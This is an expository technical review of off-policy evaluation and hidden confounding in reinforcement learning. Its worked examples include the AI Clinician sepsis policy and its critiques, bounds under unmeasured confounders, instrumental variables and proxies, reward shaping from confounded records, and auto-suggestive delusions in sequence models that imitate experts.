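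Rare actions cause a milder form of the same problem. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) studies systems that make one decision at a time, such as choosing an item to recommend from a very large catalogue. For items the old system seldom showed, models of the reward extrapolate with a strong bias, and importance weights are very noisy. A practical remedy in such systems is to have the old policy choose at random a small part of the time, which doctors can do only in a trial. Jiang and Xie say engineers often do this so that they can use the logs later.

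### Tests with a known answer

In a simulation, researchers can run the new policy and compare the result with the estimates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does this for an invented program of family visits. Each family is at one of five levels of functioning, from 0 (greatest need) to 4. A visit raises the family's chance of moving up a level from 0.15 to 0.45 and cuts its chance of moving down from 0.30 to 0.15. Under the old policy, a family at level s receives a visit with probability 0.6 − 0.1s. Under the new policy, the probability is 0.9 at the two lowest levels and 0.1 elsewhere. The survey applies seven estimators to the same simulated records in each of 500 repetitions, with horizons from 4 to 64 periods.

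The largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities is only 1.8, so over four periods a weight can reach about 10. Over 64 periods it can reach about 2 × 10¹⁶, which is why the survey calls its longer horizons a stress test.

*Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) compared estimators on simulated robots, using 25,000 logged samples. Importance weighting and its variants gave unreliable estimates, even though 90% of the recorded actions came from the policy under evaluation and only 10% were random. The products of ratios either shrank toward zero or exploded. The paper proposes a competing method, so this result calls for some caution, but simple arithmetic supports it, since two policies that agree 90% of the time agree on 100 decisions in a row only about once in 38,000 attempts.

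### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about how much of each to give. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a policy to choose the doses. According to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, the system analyzed the records of 96,000 American patients.

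The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 states and picks doses every four hours to maximize survival at 90 days. Komorowski and colleagues evaluated it with weighted importance sampling and reported that its choices had a reliably higher value on average than the doctors'. They also found that mortality in a separate group of patients was lowest where the doctors' doses matched the AI's.

Five months earlier, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had shown how little such evidence can prove. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, helped write it. The paper tested a policy similar to the AI Clinician, also with 750 states, learned from the records of 19,275 sepsis patients. Every four hours, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of doses. Its reward was +100 if the patient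 survived and −100 if not.

Gottesman and colleagues split the data at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of the patients and evaluating it on the rest. The true value of any policy had to lie between −100 and +100, but the unweighted estimators gave values outside that range by many orders of magnitude. Estimates from a model of the patients varied less but were far too high. The doctors' policy, with a mortality of 21%, was worth about 30. The model's estimates for the learned policy went as high as 70, although a value of 50 would already mean that nobody died.

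The weighted estimators gave more plausible numbers but ranked the policies differently. With a weighted doubly robust estimator, the learned policy appeared to do better than the doctors. Weighted importance sampling without a model showed no clear advantage for the learned policy, and never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy.

The no-treatment policy did well because only patients who received neither drug had a nonzero weight, and those patients were less ill to begin with. The weights are meant to correct for this by counting each very sick untreated patient heavily, but there were hardly any such patients. Weighted importance sampling then divides by the total weight of the healthier patients, which hides the absence of the sick ones. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, another sepsis project, gives much the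 same explanation and puts its own off-policy results in a supplement.

Similarly, an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a nonzero weight under the learned policy. Those 25 stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients, so they were not typical. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

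Gottesman and colleagues also examined the second kind of evidence, that patients do best when their doses match the policy's. They plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual doses, and found a U-shaped curve with the lowest mortality where the gap was zero. But they got the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest ones doctors gave, so a large gap mainly meant that the patient was very ill. This is a serious problem for the AI Clinician's result on matching doses, which could have come about in the same way.

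### The developers' reply

In 2019 Jeter and colleagues criticized the AI Clinician after building their own version with data from 5,366 patients. In most of their runs, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the estimate for the no-drug policy uses only the healthiest patients. They said the estimate for the AI Clinician was different because it recommends, on average, more vasopressors and less fluid than doctors give.

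This shows that the AI Clinician was not simply a no-treatment policy. But it also shows that the estimator can rank an obviously bad policy above the doctors, which makes a high score for the AI Clinician much less impressive.

The reply included two further checks. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the AI's recommendation, so it was not suggesting untried treatments. This is evidence of overlap at single steps, but it is much weaker evidence of overlap over a whole stay, because a policy that matches doctors 5% of the time matches them three times in a row only once in 8,000.

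The other check used the model to simulate 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. The predicted mortality of 22.47% closely matched the 22.5% in the data, but this didn't test the model's predictions for the new policy. The score of 0.30 for drug A would pass the same kind of test. Komorowski and colleagues also stressed that they had evaluated the system only on past records and that it was far from ready for use on patients.

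### Recent medical evaluations

A larger dataset does not necessarily have a large effective sample size. The usual measure of effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², which equals the number of patients if all the weights are the same and falls to 1 if one patient has all the weight. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) calculated it for a policy that chooses drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke. The figures from Gottesman and colleagues are instead counts of patients with nonzero weight.

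| Policy | Test patients | Effective sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, learned policy (Gottesman and colleagues) | 3,855 | 25 | 0.6% |
| Sepsis, doctors' most common choices (Gottesman and colleagues) | 3,855 | 167 | 4.3% |
| Stroke, learned policy (2026) | 44,894 | 93.6 | 0.2% |

The stroke study cites 10% as a common minimum for a reliable estimate. Its largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

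Researchers often cap the weights to reduce noise, but this introduces a bias because the capped records no longer count for as many patients as they should. In the stroke study, a doubly robust estimate with weights capped at 10 differed from the FQE estimate by 0.055, more than the 0.02 the researchers had set as acceptable. After they adjusted the reward for confounding, the difference fell to 0.007.

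Some studies report several estimators together; *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four. Agreement between them is only partly reassuring, because a doubly robust estimator often starts from FQE's values, and tighter caps on the weights limit how far it can move from them.

Gottesman and colleagues recommend checking the weights first and evaluating only policies that stay fairly close to what doctors do. They also suggest policies that offer several reasonable treatments and let the doctor choose, because more of the old records then match. Such policies can improve on current practice only modestly, but that seems a sensible trade when nobody can tell from 25 patients whether a bolder policy would save lives or lead to more deaths.

 

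The estimate also depends on how researchers prepare the records. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) found that about 72% of the patients in a sepsis dataset lacked a complete 48-hour treatment record, mostly because they had left intensive care early. Excluding these patients can bias the estimate, since patients who leave early differ from those who stay. Researchers usually divide the records into four-hour intervals, but Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared several interval lengths and got the best and most stable results overall with one and two hours.

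*The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) tested the effect of regrouping records into fixed time intervals, using a simple navigation task and a diabetes simulator where the learned policies could be run. Policies trained on the regrouped records did significantly worse when run, and standard off-policy evaluation could miss the drop.

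## Hidden information behind logged decisions

Every estimator in the previous section assumes no hidden confounder. Importance weighting, fitted Q evaluation and doubly robust estimation can all be wrong, however many records there are, if the doctors acted on something that also affected recovery but that they never wrote down.

### Decisions the records do not explain

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, describe this situation as a confounded decision process. At each step the environment draws a hidden value u. The recorded decision maker sees u as well as the state s, and u also affects what happens next:

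a = β(s, u),  r = r(s, a, u),  s′ = τ(s, a, u)

Here τ is the rule that produces the next state. The records contain the states, actions and rewards but not u. The new policy π(a | s) must also choose actions without access to u.

In a second invented clinic, doctors choose once between two drugs, again called A and B, with no follow-up. Half the patients have a mild form of the disease and half a severe form. The doctors can see which form each patient has, and they give A to 90% of mild patients and 10% of severe ones. For 1,000 patients, we would expect the following.

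| Severity (unrecorded) | Drug | Patients | Recoveries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | A | 450 | 360 | 0.80 |
| Mild | B | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |
| Severe | A | 50 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Severe | B | 450 | 180 | 0.40 |

Without the severity column, the records show 370 recoveries among the 500 patients given A (74%) and 225 among the 500 given B (45%). But B is the better drug for both kinds of patient. If everyone got A, 50% would recover (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50). If everyone got B, 65% would. A program that chooses the drug with the higher recorded recovery rate will give everyone A, and the recovery rate will fall from 59.5% under the doctors' choices to 50%.

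This error differs from the one in the first clinic because nobody does anything after the prescription. A lack of overlap also isn't the cause, since both kinds of patient received both drugs.

Importance weighting gives each patient on A a weight of 2, because half of all patients got A, so the estimate is 2 × 370 / 1,000 = 0.74. The correct weights are 1/0.9 for mild patients and 1/0.1 for severe ones. They give (360/0.9 + 10/0.1) / 1,000 = 0.50, but calculating them requires the missing column. Fitted Q evaluation averages the outcomes of the patients on A and also gets 0.74. The doubly robust estimate is 0.74 too, because both the weights and the model are wrong.

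Shi, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation*, point out that no check on the data can establish that there are no hidden confounders. A clinic where A really cured 74% of all patients and B cured 45% would produce the same records.

Real hospital records have gaps like this. Namkoong and colleagues note that emergency patients often have no existing record at the hospital, and that an undiagnosed heart condition can delay both the diagnosis of sepsis and treatment with antibiotics. In *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) warn that a learned policy may copy the way doctors withdraw treatment from patients moving to comfort care.

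### Worst-case bounds

The records still rule some values out. If everyone had received A, the half who actually got it would have recovered at a rate of 0.74. Nobody knows how the other half would have done, but their recovery rate must lie between 0 and 1. So

0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0 ≤ value of A ≤ 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 1

which is 0.37 to 0.87. The same calculation for B gives 0.225 to 0.725. Both ranges contain the true values, 0.50 and 0.65, but they overlap so much that either drug could be the better one.

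With two drugs and a yes-or-no outcome, these bounds can never show that one drug is better, whatever the numbers. If a share p of patients got A, the lower bound for A is at most p and the upper bound for B is at least p. The bounds also can't show that either drug would beat the doctors' current results, because each drug's lower bound counts only recoveries that the doctors already achieved. Namkoong and colleagues attribute bounds of this kind to the economist Charles Manski and say they are too conservative to show which of two actions is better.

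### Limiting the hidden factor's influence

To get narrower bounds, an analyst has to assume a limit on how strongly the hidden factor affected decisions. Namkoong and colleagues express this limit as a number Γ (gamma). For two patients with the same recorded history but different hidden values, the odds that the doctors choose one action over another may differ by at most a factor of Γ. If Γ is 1, the hidden factor has no influence on decisions. In the clinic, the odds of getting A are 9 to 1 for mild patients and 1 to 9 for severe ones, so Γ is 81.

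Much less than that would make A's lead meaningless. Suppose the drugs are identical and 595 of the 1,000 patients will recover on either. If the doctors give A to 62% of the patients who will recover and 32% of the others, the recorded recovery rates will again be 0.74 for A and 0.45 for B. That corresponds to a Γ of about 3.5.

With many decisions, a small influence is enough. In an example from Namkoong and colleagues, the outcome is 1 for half of all patients and 0 for the rest, whatever anyone does. The recorded decision maker has some idea of which patients are which, and chooses action 1 slightly more often for the lucky ones. An analyst who evaluates "always choose action 1" over T decisions, using action probabilities estimated from each patient's history, will get

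Γ^(T/2) / (1 + Γ^(T/2))

even with unlimited data. The true value is 0.5. If Γ is 2, the decision maker chooses action 1 for 59% of the lucky patients and 41% of the others. The estimate is then 0.59 after one decision, 0.85 after five and 0.97 after ten. The opposite policy, which is exactly as good, gets 0.03.

Namkoong and colleagues therefore study a milder case, in which a hidden factor influences only one decision and the analyst knows which. In sepsis care, that decision might be the choice of antibiotics on arrival, if the team then follows a protocol based on recorded measurements. A simple lower bound divides every positive return by Γ and multiplies every negative one by Γ. They derive a tighter bound from a regression whose squared error counts Γ times as much when the prediction is too high. The regression estimates how badly patients who got a different action might have done.

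In the clinic with Γ set to 2, this regression predicts a success rate of at least 0.59 on A for the patients who got B. The value of A is then at least 0.37 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.66, compared with the simple bound of 0.37. By the same method, the value of B is at most 0.54, so A appears better. This conclusion is false because the real Γ is 81, not 2. The tighter bound is only as reliable as the assumed Γ, which has to come from people who know how the doctors decide.

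Namkoong and colleagues tested both bounds in simulations. Their sepsis simulator had 1,440 patient states, eight combinations of treatments and up to five decisions. They compared giving and withholding antibiotics at the start, with the best available treatment afterwards. Antibiotics were better in the simulator, but ordinary estimates exaggerated the advantage. In data generated with a Γ of 5, the tighter bounds showed that antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. The simple bounds showed this only up to 1.75, far below the actual confounding level of 5.

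The other simulation used a model of a real trial with minimally verbal autistic children. One policy began with language therapy and added a speech-generating device at week 12 for children who were slow to respond. The other used the device throughout. The hidden factor, with a Γ of 2, was the clinicians' sense of which children the device would help. When the first policy was worse, ordinary estimates still ranked it first, but the new bounds correctly showed that confounding could explain its lead. When the first policy was better, the new bounds could confirm this up to a Γ of 4.2. In data without confounding, they could confirm it up to 2.78, compared with 1.32 for the simple bound.

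These are good results for a hard problem, but the researchers designed each simulation with only one confounded decision. They also found that beyond about ten decisions, too few records matched the new policy. They left open how to handle even two to five confounded decisions, where the optimization becomes much harder.

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, calculate bounds for processes that go on indefinitely. The bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them is consistent with the data and the assumed Γ. Kallus and Zhou have to assume that past actions do not influence the hidden factor. Without this assumption, they say, the bounds might have to widen exponentially with the number of steps.

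### When the data determine the answer

A policy's value is identified if unlimited records would determine it exactly. Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, work out when the value is identified if hidden factors affect the next state but not the reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each of H steps, so the error in a value estimate cannot exceed H.

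| Hidden factor | What unlimited data can give |
|---|---|
| Drawn afresh at each step, with limited influence on decisions | Bounds only; two worlds with the same records can differ by 2εH, where ε shrinks to 0 as Γ approaches 1 |
| Drawn afresh, with unlimited influence | The error can be nearly as large as H |
| Carries over from step to step | No general solution; fitted Q evaluation can be wrong by an amount proportional to H |
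| Fixed for the whole record | The exact value, under further conditions |

The proof for the first row constructs two worlds in which an action leads to a good state only under a hidden condition. In the first world, the condition holds slightly less than half the time, but the recorded agent takes the action slightly more often when it holds. In the second world, both are reversed. The two effects cancel, so the action succeeds half the time in both sets of records. If a new policy always takes the action, the action succeeds with probability ½ − ε in the first world and ½ + ε in the second. With ε = 0.05 and 20 steps, the policy's value differs between the worlds by 2 points out of a possible 20, but it is impossible to determine from the records which world produced them.

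The result for factors that carry over is more surprising, because it holds even if the recorded decisions did not depend on the hidden factor. Fitted Q evaluation fails in that case because it joins steps from different records. Importance weighting would still be correct on average, because it keeps each record whole.

A hidden factor that never changes, such as an unrecorded genetic condition, is easier to handle because each record gives repeated evidence about it. Kausik and colleagues group the records by how their states change over time, evaluate the new policy within each group, and average the results, weighted by group size. The records must be long enough to show each group's typical course, the groups must differ noticeably in situations that come up often, and the data must cover what the new policy does. In a sepsis simulation with 60 steps per patient and diabetes status hidden,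 the method did much better than methods that ignored the hidden condition. It would be useless in the invented clinic, because each patient there has only one decision and one outcome.

### Instruments and proxies

Additional variables can sometimes make up for the missing one. One such variable is an instrument, which changes which action people take but has no other connection to the outcome. *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses one to measure the long-term effect of a video platform's app advertisements. The platform can't observe rival companies' bidding, which affects both whether a user sees the advertisement and whether the user downloads the app. The instrument is the platform's own decision to bid for the advertising slot.

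The instrument has to meet four conditions, given the recorded state:

- It is unrelated to the hidden factor.
- It changes how likely the action is.
- It affects the reward and the next state only through the action.
- The hidden factor does not change how much difference the action makes.

Suppose the clinic runs short of drug A on random days, and on those days doctors give it to 50% of mild patients instead of 90%. Treatment of severe patients doesn't change. The share of all patients who get A falls from 50% to 30%, and the recovery rate rises from 0.595 to 0.615. Xu and colleagues' formula extrapolates from these two recovery rates to estimate the rate under a policy that gives A to a share π of patients. The weight on normal days is (π − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3), and the weight on shortage days is 1 minus that. If everyone gets A, the estimated recovery rate is 3.5 × 0.595 − 2.5 × 0.615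 = 0.545. If nobody does, it is 0.645.

The instrument ranks the drugs correctly, but it gives a gap of 0.10 when the true gap is 0.15. The fourth condition fails in this clinic because B's advantage is 0.10 for mild patients and 0.20 for severe ones, and the shortages changed treatment only for mild patients. A weak instrument also makes the estimate very noisy. If shortages had moved A's share only from 50% to 49%, the weights would be 51 and −50.

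A proxy is a recorded variable that imperfectly reflects the hidden one. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests the use of a proxy in a simulated dosing problem where the doctor knows how sensitive each patient is to the drug. The new policy receives a noisy signal of that sensitivity as an extra input, and the paper reports that this is enough to correct the bias, though the noise in the test was small. Suppose instead that the clinic has a blood test that classifies severity correctly 80% of the time, and an analyst adjusts for its result as if it were the severity itself. The estimates become 0.70 for A and 0.48 for B, still in the wrong order.

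Two such tests can solve the problem if their errors are independent and the doctors did not use the results. Shi and colleagues look for a "bridge function", which assigns a number to each result of one test so that the numbers average to the right success rate at every level of the hidden factor. They can find this function using the other test, without seeing the hidden factor. Among patients on A with a "mild" result on the first test, 78.4% recovered and 78.4% also had a "mild" result on the second. Among those with a "severe" result on the first test, both figures are 61.5%. The bridge function for A is therefore 1 if the second test result is "mild" and 0 if it is "severe". Its average over all 1,000 patients is 0.50, the true value of A.

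The tests must carry enough information to separate all the levels of the hidden factor, so two coin flips would not work. Shi and colleagues tried their method on 10,000 simulated records of 100 steps each. When the true value was 4.94, their method estimated 5.01, while a method that ignored the hidden state estimated 7.0. When the confounding ran in the opposite direction, the true value was 5.03, and their method estimated 5.07 while the other estimated 3.01.

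Sometimes no single dataset has everything an analyst needs. Liao and colleagues combine several datasets, with an instrument in one and proxies in another. Combining them requires knowing which causal relationships are the same in every setting the data came from and in the setting where the policy will be used.

### A reward signal from confounded records

Li and colleagues use confounded records to help a new program learn faster. Their program will practise in the real environment, where it gets the true reward, but that reward may be too sparse to learn from quickly. They add a term based on a function φ of the state, called a potential:

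r′ = r + φ(s′) − φ(s)

The program gets a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential φ and a penalty for moving to one with a lower potential. A natural choice for φ is V*, the value of each state under the best possible policy, and old records seem a convenient source for it.

A robot walking down a hallway illustrates the difficulty. At each step, it takes either a small or a big step. If it is stable, a small step moves it forward and keeps it stable, while a big step makes it unstable. If it is unstable, only one of the two step sizes will steady it and move it forward. The correct size is random, and the robot cannot see which one it is. The robot earns 1 for moving forward and loses 1 for failing to steady itself.

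Two recorded demonstrators can see the required step size. One always takes it when unstable, while the other always takes the wrong one. Li and colleagues give these values for the start of the hallway.

| Source of the values | Unstable | Stable | Bonus for becoming stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for a robot that cannot see the step size | 5.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Competent demonstrator's records | 10 | 10 | 0 |
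| Incompetent demonstrator's records | −23 | −42 | −19 |

The competent demonstrator's records give the robot no reason to become stable, because instability does no harm to someone who always knows the right step. The incompetent demonstrator's records would penalize the robot for becoming stable. One fault is that the demonstrators' values are averages of their own returns, so they reflect what those demonstrators would do next, as in the first clinic. The other is that the values depend on information the robot will never have, so it can't even copy the competent demonstrator's habits perfectly.

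The figures of 5.0 and 5.5 don't seem to follow from the paper's stated rules. A stable robot that takes ten small steps should earn 10, and an unstable one about 9. The example's point, that stability is better, holds either way.

### An optimistic bound as the potential

Instead of estimating V*, Li and colleagues calculate an upper bound on it by applying the worst-case reasoning from the clinic at every step, from the last to the first:

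V̄(s) = max over a of { β(a | s) · [r̃(s, a) + average V̄(s′)] + (1 − β(a | s)) · [b + max V̄(s′)] }

Here β(a | s) is how often the records show action a in state s, and r̃(s, a) is the average reward that followed. V̄(s′) is averaged over the next states recorded after a. The last bracket covers the occasions when the demonstrator took a different action. Nobody knows what a would have led to then, so the formula assumes the highest possible reward, b, and the best possible next state. For the clinic, the formula gives 0.87, the top of A's range, which is above the best achievable value of 0.65.

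With records from several demonstrators, each bound is valid, so they take the lowest one for each state. For the robot, the main text reports 9.0 for unstable and 9.5 for stable, while the appendix has 7.6 and 9.3. Both pairs reward the robot for becoming stable. (If a stable start is really worth 10, neither 9.5 nor 9.3 is a true upper bound, so the example supports the ordering better than the guarantee.)

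An upper bound on a state's value is useful because the program will visit a state that looks better than it is and correct the estimate. If a good state looks bad, the program may avoid it and never correct the error. Li and colleagues prove that using such an upper bound as the potential reduces the loss from exploration for a learning algorithm that favors rarely tried actions. For actions that the potential reveals to be clearly poor, their limit on the total loss during learning grows with the fifth power of the episode length instead of the sixth.

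The experiments tested this in small grid worlds with wind, where the program had to reach a goal without being blown into lava. The demonstrators could detect the wind, but the records left it out. One demonstrator took a short northern route past the lava, moving only when the air was still. The records made this route look safe to a program that could not detect the wind, although it was dangerous. The table gives the share of states in which the program had learned the best action by the end of training.

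| Potential | Empty grid | Lava, easy | Lava, hard | Lava maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' upper bound | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Highest demonstrator value | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Average demonstrator value | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Lowest demonstrator value | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The choice of potential mattered much more in the maze than in the empty grid, where the wind did little harm. The bottom row is a poor baseline because the unshaped algorithm is designed for rewards between 0 and 1 and starts with estimates that are far too high for these grids. Comparing the shaped versions with each other is fairer, but the demonstrator values combine both of the faults described above, so the table does not isolate the effect of hidden wind.

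None of these potentials changes which policy is best, because the added terms cancel over a whole episode apart from a constant. A program shaped by the incompetent demonstrator's values would still find the best policy eventually, but those values would push it in the wrong direction for a long time, and the lava programs had only 20,000 training steps. Using a biased score as the reward itself can make the wrong policy optimal.

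For a program that cannot practise, *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) uses a lower bound on the value of each action, which assumes the worst reward and the worst next state whenever the demonstrator did something else. In one test, the program learns the video game Pong from records that hide the opponent. The demonstrator, who can see the opponent, hits the ball to the center only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so shots to the center look better in the records than they are. Across twelve Atari games altered to hide information in this way, the cautious method consistently beat the standard one.

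### Robots with missing sensors

Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, extend the upper bound to simulated robots whose movements vary continuously. The formula can't be applied directly because any exact movement has probability zero, and no program can search every possible next state for the best one. They replace the probability of an action with the density of a fitted bell curve, and search only some predicted nearby states. They also average over the recorded actions instead of taking the maximum, which makes sense only if the demonstrator was competent. After these changes, the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound, but using it to shape the reward still cannot change the best policy.

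Removing sensor readings from six standard tasks produced 18 variants. The records came from robots that had all their sensors. The table shows the best scores for some of the variants. The last column is for a program with a memory of past observations and no shaping.

| Robot and missing reading | No shaping | Upper-bound shaping | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, thigh angle | 1,450 | 2,762 | 2,432 |
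| One-legged hopper, all joint and torso angles | 304 | 305 | 460 |
| Two-legged "cheetah", front-tip angle | 2,013 | 2,055 | 7,957 |
| Four-legged "ant", forward speed | 3,084 | 3,389 | 994 |
| Four-legged "ant", one rotation speed of the torso | 3,750 | 2,963 | 1,225 |

A hopper with all its sensors scores about 3,300, so shaping recovered most of the score lost by removing the thigh angle. Over all 18 variants, the score with shaping averaged 1.29 times the score without it, but the median was only 1.09 times. Potentials from two methods that ignore confounding averaged 0.85 and 0.96 times the score without shaping. Results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 836 for the shaped hopper without its thigh angle.

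The program with memory had a higher average, 1.93, but a lower median, 0.89. It did very well on some hopper and cheetah variants, probably because a robot's recent movements can often reveal a missing angle. There, recovering the hidden information helped far more than bounding its effect. On the ant, however, the program with memory did much worse than no shaping.

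## Sequence models that treat their own actions as evidence

Some of the robots in the previous section did well because a memory of past observations let them recover a missing sensor reading. But memory can also mislead a program that learned from experts who had information it lacks. If the program remembers its own actions as well as its observations, it may treat an action it chose without that information as evidence of something only an expert would have known.

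Sequence models predict the next item in a sequence from everything before it. Language models are the best-known kind. Engineers can turn a sequence model into a policy by training it on records of an expert at work, having it predict the expert's next action, and carrying out that action. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* that this can fail even if the model predicts the expert perfectly. They call the failure an auto-suggestive delusion.

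### The prize and the frog

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize in it and the other with a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows which box has the prize always opens that box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box someone opens. A model that watches the expert open box 1 should conclude that the prize is there:

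P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 in the sum is the probability that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1, and the 0 is the probability that it opens box 1 when the prize is in box 2. So P(prize | a = 1) = 1, which is correct for the expert because it opens box 1 only when the prize is there.

When the model has to choose, it gives each box a probability of ½ before any is open, so it picks at random, say box 1. If it then adds this pick to its record and predicts what comes next, the same formula as before again gives 1. It would also have given 1 if the model had picked box 2.

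The correct calculation treats the pick as an intervention. A random pick has the same probability q wherever the prize is, so q cancels:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

The same error occurs when the expert is imperfect. If the expert opens the right box 90% of the time, the model predicts the prize with probability 0.9 after its own random pick, although the correct probability is still ½.

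The correction depends on knowing what causes what, which the list of boxes and prizes doesn't show. If the host instead waited until the player touched a box and then slipped the prize into it, the list would look the same, but a blind pick really would win every time.

### Many steps

Over a longer series of actions and observations, the model should choose its next action from

P(a_{t+1} | do(a_1, …, a_t), o_1, …, o_t)

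The model treats past observations as evidence about θ and past actions as interventions. After each step, it multiplies the probability of each possible θ by how likely the new observation is under that θ, given the action. It does not multiply by how likely an expert who knew θ would have been to take that action.

The resulting behavior amounts to Thompson sampling, a standard method for learning by trial and error. The program draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts as if it were true. It then updates the probabilities based on the result and draws again. It still occasionally tries unlikely hypotheses, so early bad luck does not rule out a good option for long. This exploration follows from imitating an expert whose knowledge is hidden, as long as the program treats its own actions as interventions, so Ortega and colleagues did not add a separate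 mechanism for it.

They illustrate the difference with five slot machines, or "arms". The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. Before the first pull, each arm has a 0.20 chance of being the best. We can use these figures to calculate the probability that arm 3 is the best after it is pulled once.

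| Result of the pull | Own action treated as evidence | Own action treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Pays out | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Pays nothing | 0.33 | 0.08 |

In the lower left figure, a pull that gives no reward makes arm 3 look better to the model than before, because the model gives more weight to "an expert" having chosen the arm than to the missing reward. Pulling the arm again raises its probability further, whatever the reward.

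Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. When the model treated its actions as evidence, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times in one run, pulled a different wrong arm 14 times in another, and found the best arm in the third. When it treated its actions as interventions, it pulled the best arm in at least eight of the last ten pulls in all three runs. The runs are illustrations, not a proper test. They also look too repetitive for the expert described in the paper. Even a model that assigns probability 1 to an arm being best should pull that arm only 60% of the time, yet in one run the model pulls arm 3 eighteen times in a row, which would happen about once in 10,000 tries. The expert used in the runs may have been more consistent than the one described.

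### Training with an expert on call

A model trained only to predict sequences does not separate its own actions from an expert's. Ortega and colleagues describe a training procedure that teaches it to:

1. Draw a hidden θ and show it to the expert but not to the model.
2. Let the model predict the expert's next action and pick its own action from that prediction.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done at this point. Penalize the model by −log P(expert's action), then discard the expert's answer.
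4. Carry out the model's action and penalize the model by −log P(observation) for what actually happens.

The penalty in step 3 is called the counterfactual signal because it concerns an action nobody took, and the penalty in step 4 is called the factual signal. The paper proves that a flexible enough model that minimizes both will treat its past actions as interventions and its past observations as evidence. This is because the model chose all its actions during training without knowing θ, so they carry no information about θ, and the model learns not to infer anything about θ from them.

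Recorded demonstrations cannot replace the expert. If the recorded expert pulled arm 3 and the model picks arm 2, the record does not show what reward arm 2 would have given. Using another record that starts with arm 2 doesn't help, because that record probably comes from a game in which arm 2 was the best. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence has this problem. Ortega and colleagues leave learning from demonstrations alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about the hidden variable.

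In DAgger, an older imitation method, an expert also says what to do in situations the learner's own actions have led to. The purpose is to cover situations missing from the demonstrations. The benefit shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, but when some information is hidden, the learner always needs an expert.

### When it does no harm

The problem disappears if the model can observe θ, because its own action then adds no information about θ, and conditioning and intervening give the same prediction. It nearly disappears if the observations are rich enough to reveal θ. Robert and Qader (2026) borrow a similar rule from robotics in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of language-model training. In one example, a driving program that has the exact layout of the street is used to train a second program that has only a camera. This works because the second program can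 recover the layout from the picture.

Rich observations help keep predictions accurate for a program that behaves much like the expert, but may do little for one that tries something unusual. Suppose a label on the boxes names the right one 95% of the time. A program that follows the label wins 95% of its games, close to the predicted 100%. A program that opens the other box wins only 5%, but its predicted win rate is also 100%, because the expert went against the label only when they knew it was wrong.

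### Is this confounding?

Researchers disagree about whether to call these delusions "observational confounding". Ortega and colleagues state in a footnote that the two are unrelated, although they call θ a confounder in their main text. Douglas and colleagues use the term for the delusion itself, and a survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), also describes the action and the outcome as confounded by θ. In the footnote, Ortega and colleagues probably mean a narrower problem, in which models rely on incidental features of what they observe.

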